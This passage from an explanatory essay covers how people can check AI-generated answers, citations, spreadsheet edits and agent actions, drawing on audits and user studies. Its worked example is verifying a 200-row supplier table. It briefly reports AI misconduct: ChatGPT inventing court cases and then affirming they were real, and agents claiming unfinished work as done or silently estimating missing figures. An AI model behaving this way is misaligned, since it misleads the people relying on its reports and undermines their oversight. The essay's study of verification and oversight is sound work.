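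Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people make that comparison for four search engines, using 1,450 queries. They measured two things:

```
citation recall    = statements fully supported by their references
                     ÷ all statements about the world
citation precision = references that support their statement
                     ÷ all references
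```

An answer with ten sentences and one accurate reference has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. On average, the engines reached 74.5% precision and 51.5% recall, so nearly half of their sentences lacked full support. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate references. This is probably because some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the references accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant text.

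Those results date from early 2023. Later audits separate the ways a reference can fail, the simplest being that the page doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Between 5% and 18% did not open. Between 3% and 13% had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed.

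Software can remove most dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker written in 83 lines of Python, the share of dead links fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged.

Checking whether a cited page supports a claim is harder than checking whether the page exists. Three audits from 2026 attempted this on a large scale. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports by 14 models. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined references to medical papers. The third audit, which the AI company Oumi carried out for the New York Times, covered the AI summaries above Google's search results (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*).

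| Audit | What it judged | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Claims with references, 11 leading models | 39% to 77%, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 references to real papers, three models | 37.4% fully, 46.7% partly |
| Webb | 4,876 claims in Google's summaries | 67% |

These figures don't show that references have become worse since 2023, because the questions and standards differ. People judged the references in 2023, while other models did most of the judging in 2026. The methods used in 2026 also probably made the results look worse than they were. The judges in *OpenBioRQ* read only each paper's title and abstract, so they could miss support in the body of the paper. Oumi compared the summaries only with the passages Google's links pointed to. Onweller and colleagues treated a reference at the end of a passage as covering every sentence before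 it that had no reference of its own.

Even so, the gap between how many links work and how many of the cited pages support the claim is too large for method alone to explain. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, at least 94% of the leading models' links opened and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. A reader who clicks on a link and glances at the headline will usually be reassured, whether or not the page contains the claim.

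Unsupported claims can still be true. Google's summaries correctly answered 91% of the audit's questions, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. A summary can also be wrong even when its source is right. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* mentions a summary that found the right website, which listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but said there was no record of his induction.

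A long list of sources doesn't show that a model worked carefully. Onweller and colleagues limited two models to 2 tool calls per report, then gradually raised the limit to 150. The share of claims supported by their references fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked. The researchers suspect that the models mixed up facts from the many pages they had read.

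Revising a report can also damage its references. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that when the research agent Sonar DR had to reflect on its own reports and rewrite them, 68% of the new versions contained no references. A user who checked the first draft therefore has to check the references again in the final one.

Quotations make it faster to check a claim against its source, because the reader, or a harness such as WebGPT's, can search the page for the exact words. But an accurate quotation can still mislead if the next sentence on the page limits or withdraws it.

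### Visible code and formulas

A reference shows where a fact came from but not what the agent then calculated with it. In 2023, tools such as Code Interpreter began showing users the code behind an answer. That helps people who can read Python, which many spreadsheet users can't.

In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) proposed that name for tools that help people double-check a model's output. The Microsoft Research team described work with a model as a cycle of prompt, response and audit. During the audit, the user may find that the response is right, that it contains a mistake, or that the prompt itself was wrong.

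One tool translates the model's code back into plain steps. If a user asks for average monthly sales, the model may write a program that divides the sales column by 12. The tool then displays "Column sales divided by 12", which the user can edit. A user whose table covers only nine months can see the problem without reading code.

The second example, ColDeco, splits a calculated column into helper columns that show the intermediate results, and groups rows by how the program behaved on them. For a program meant to build initials from first, middle and last names, ColDeco put the rows with initials in one group and the rows with a missing value in another. A user can then look at a row or two from each group instead of scrolling through the whole table.

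Such views show faulty logic and values typed in where formulas belong, but not whether a correct formula is using last year's price. A plain-language description written by a model can also misstate the code, so the formula is still better evidence.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an Excel agent that lets users check its work as it goes. PISTA pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills, and the user can correct just that step.

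Sixteen people used both PISTA and a version of the same agent that did everything at once. With PISTA, they noticed slightly more problems per session (2.12 versus 1.75) and gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done. But they met about the same share of the tasks' requirements with PISTA (53%) as with the other version (50%). Only six people used the feature that displays formulas.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people can oversee agents properly only by taking part in the work as it happens. Their study supports this more strongly for understanding than for accuracy. One participant said that trusting PISTA more had made thorough checking feel less necessary.

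### Lists of changes

Programmers have long reviewed a colleague's work as a list of differences between the old version and the new one. Agents that edit documents and workbooks can present their work in the same way:

```
Costs!B3    290             →  390
Costs!B6    =SUM(B2:B5)     →  1240
```

The second line shows that the agent replaced a formula with a number, a problem that the finished sheet would hide. If ordinary software makes the list by comparing two saved files, the list will also include edits that the agent didn't mention, but not cells that the agent should have changed and left alone.

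Change lists also get longer as tasks get larger. The average task in SpreadsheetBench 2 involves nearly 600 changed cells, and few people would read 600 lines carefully. Grouping the changes helps, because a reviewer can check 200 copies of one formula with a single decision, provided the software confirms that they are copies.

The same format works for research. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes a workbook of 507 findings that an agent had collected about the impact of scholars' work. Each row showed a finding, its source and the agent's reasoning, and reviewers could accept, edit or reject the finding. They could also add rows for findings the agent had missed, which partly makes up for the main weakness of a change list.

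The reviewers checked whether the agent had matched each scholar to the right author profile, instead of going through the scholars' publications row by row. If that match is wrong, the whole list of publications may be wrong, so one check covers many rows.

### Logs of calls and returns

A log records which tools the agent called, with which inputs, and what each call returned. It would show that the agent in the order-sheet example had multiplied 48,271 instead of 48,217, or that a price came from a page the agent opened in May. The harness can write the log without the model's help. Many products display a summary instead, and if a model wrote the summary, it can contain the same mistakes as the closing message.

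Even a complete log records only what the tools returned, so it doesn't show rows that a query left out. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a record of actions is not enough, and that research agents should link each important claim to the specific evidence for it and keep contradictory evidence visible. The links would also save time, because a reader who doubts one figure could go straight to its source instead of reading through 300 tool calls.

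### Recalculating the result and inspecting the final state

Independent recalculation uses a different method to compute a result again from the same inputs. If an agent's script reports total sales, the user can add up the sales column in the spreadsheet program. This catches mistakes in the script and in copying, but not a wrong input, because both methods will give the same wrong total.

When a recomputed total doesn't match the original, either calculation could be wrong. The code that Kaynar and colleagues used to recompute totals sometimes rejected correct answers because it misinterpreted the task, for example when the task required a total after conversion.

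End-state checks began in benchmarks, but users can also do them by opening the cart, looking in the sent-mail folder, or closing and reopening a file. These checks are the best protection against an agent that reports finishing a job when it hasn't. Some work has to be tried out as well as inspected, as with the gearbox that built without errors but couldn't turn.

End-state checks cover only the places someone looks. An agent may put the right pizza in the cart but also sign the user up for a newsletter. To find such side effects, the user needs a list of everything that changed, which is one reason to combine these methods.

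### Asking a second model

A second model used as a checker may repeat the first model's mistakes, even though it can read every reference and every row without fatigue. The two may have learned from much of the same text, and they can misread an ambiguous page in the same way. If the second model also sees the first model's reasoning, it may simply accept that reasoning.

Asking the same model to check its own work is even less reliable. Gordon and colleagues warn against it and give the example of a lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a court document. ChatGPT made up the cases it cited, and when the lawyer asked whether they were real, it answered that they were. The judge fined the lawyer.

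Tests on easy examples can make even a purpose-built checker look more reliable than it is. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) set an automatic checker to catch 90% of the bad references in a collection of easy examples. On harder examples that people had labelled, it caught 37%. At that rate, it would miss more than 30 of the 50 bad references in a report, when a user might expect it to miss five.

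A second model checks work better when it has something definite to compare it with. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, two judge models agreed on only 67% of runs when they classified what an agent had done wrong, but on 94% when they compared its final answer with the known correct one. A user without a known answer can still give the second model the claim and the source page, leave out the first model's explanation, ask which sentence supports the claim, and then read that sentence.

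### When the reference may be wrong

All these checks compare the work with something else, which can itself be wrong. Google objected to Oumi's audit partly because SimpleQA, the question set it used, contains wrong answers. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on a version Google had corrected are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. Faulty answers are therefore unlikely to explain the main findings, although they could explain individual errors.

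Ordinary sources conflict too. The Decoder mentions a summary that gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986. The summary's sources were a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Counting the pages that give each year wouldn't settle the question, because pages often copy from one another, and three that repeat the same press release amount to a single source.

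When sources conflict, it is better to look for one that was in a position to know, such as the museum for its opening date or the official register for a company's address. The date of the source also matters, since an old price list may have been right when it was published. If the conflict remains, the table should contain both values with their sources and a note that the question is open. Otherwise, an agent that has to fill one cell with one number will pick a value, and readers won't see that the sources disagreed.

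### How often people check

In Sabouri and colleagues' study, 69% of participants said they double-check AI calculations by hand, and 75% worried about missing errors they would have caught if they had done the work themselves. Participants split evenly on whether they would follow an AI's statistical recommendation over their own judgement.

The best data on how people behave come from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97% in August 2026.

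If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore also tested how people respond to dangerous commands. According to the website Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

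Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. But even if people were three times as attentive in their own projects, they would let more than half of such commands through. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. A plan is a single document containing real choices, and people seem to read it, though they may reject some plans as a matter of taste.

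Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied what happens when people try to check an agent's work. In their first study, 12 employees of a technology company used a browser agent for several tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

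The researchers then tried different ways of presenting the agent's work. Users did worst with a flowchart of its steps, judging 57% of the answers correctly, and best with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, at 77%. The tasks differed between formats, so part of this gap may be chance. But users who wrongly accepted an answer after seeing the flowchart often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a number.

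In the last study, 12 other people judged answers with the ordinary log and with a new interface built around that list. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when users caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when users missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

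Going by the published averages, users accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The four extra points came from two correct answers that users had rejected when they had only the log. The new interface saved some time but didn't help users find more errors, and it made them more confident about the ones they missed. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### Whether checking is worth the time

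These results give some support to the view that checking costs more than it saves. A simple rule shows when it does:

```
a check pays for itself if   p × d × L > c

p = chance that the result is wrong     L = cost of an error that nobody catches
d = chance that the check finds it      c = cost of the check
```

In the last study, a review took about four minutes and caught 13 of 24 errors, or 54%. If one result in 20 is wrong, such a review is worthwhile only when missing an error would be worse than losing about two and a half hours of work (4 ÷ (0.05 × 0.54) ≈ 148 minutes). That is usually true of a payment to a new supplier, but clearly not of a restaurant suggestion.

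Anthropic makes a similar case for fewer permission requests, saying that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes. But those users may have been more active to begin with, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality.

Checking selectively has better evidence behind it than not checking at all. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment with a search tool that coloured numbers by the model's confidence score. People spotted incorrect information faster because they knew where to look first. The colouring can't help them find a wrong number with a high score.

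As users of Claude Code gain experience, they also appear to stop approving every action and instead interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. According to the online wiki jc-aiwiki, which summarises a study by Anthropic, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users do so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. The data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

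Selective checking itself takes effort, because someone has to choose what to check. Gordon and colleagues suggest judging a checking tool by whether, over a week, it saves its users more time than it takes. This test is sensible for tools that people use every day, but it gives too little weight to rare but serious errors.

### A table of 200 suppliers

Suppose a buyer has a trade association's list of 200 packaging suppliers and asks an agent to find each one's annual capacity in tonnes. The agent searches the web and fills a spreadsheet with 200 rows, each with a supplier's name, its capacity and the address of the page the figure came from. Reading all 200 pages at two minutes each would take the buyer nearly seven hours, while three checks would take a little over an hour in total.

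The first is a count. If the sheet has 197 rows, three suppliers are missing. If it has 200, the agent may still have entered one supplier twice and left out another, so the buyer should also count the different names:

```
=ROWS(UNIQUE(A2:A201))
```

The second check is to compare the column's total with an outside figure. The association's yearbook lists its members' capacity as 96,000 tonnes a year, but the column adds up to 99,780, which is 3,780 more. Entering 420 as 4,200 would add exactly that much, so the buyer can look for a row with 4,200 in it and open the page for that row.

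A matching total would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that every figure is right. One figure may be 300 too high and another 300 too low, or the agent may have swapped two suppliers' figures. The total also has to cover the same year and companies as the agent's figures, or a difference doesn't show that the agent made a mistake.

For the third check, the buyer picks 30 rows at random, opens their pages and compares the name, number, unit and year. The spreadsheet program should do the picking. The first 30 rows aren't a random sample, and a sample chosen by the agent would pass through the model that the buyer is trying to check. If *w* of the 200 rows are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

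```
1 − C(200 − w, 30) ÷ C(200, 30)
```

Here *C(a, b)* is again the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

| Wrong rows | Share of the table | Chance that 30 rows include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 10 | 5% | 81% |
| 20 | 10% | 97% |

If 5% of the rows are wrong, the buyer will find at least one about four times in five. A sample without errors is therefore good evidence that the table doesn't contain 20 wrong rows, but weak evidence that it doesn't contain five. The buyer would have to check around 50 rows to raise the chance of catching a 5% error rate to about 95%.

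If ten rows in the table are wrong, a sample of 30 contains 1.5 of them on average, so a buyer who corrects only the sampled errors leaves eight or nine in the table. Asking why a row is wrong is more useful. If the agent copied a figure in American short tons as if it were in metric tonnes, the buyer can filter the table for American suppliers and check all of their rows.

Random sampling also gives every row the same chance of being checked, though some rows may matter more to the buyer. If ten suppliers account for half the capacity, it makes sense to check all ten and take the random sample from the other 190.

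None of the three checks reliably finds a mistake on a supplier's own website. If a company closed a factory last year and never updated its page, the row will still match the page, and the yearbook may contain the same old figure. The buyer has to ask the supplier before placing a large order.
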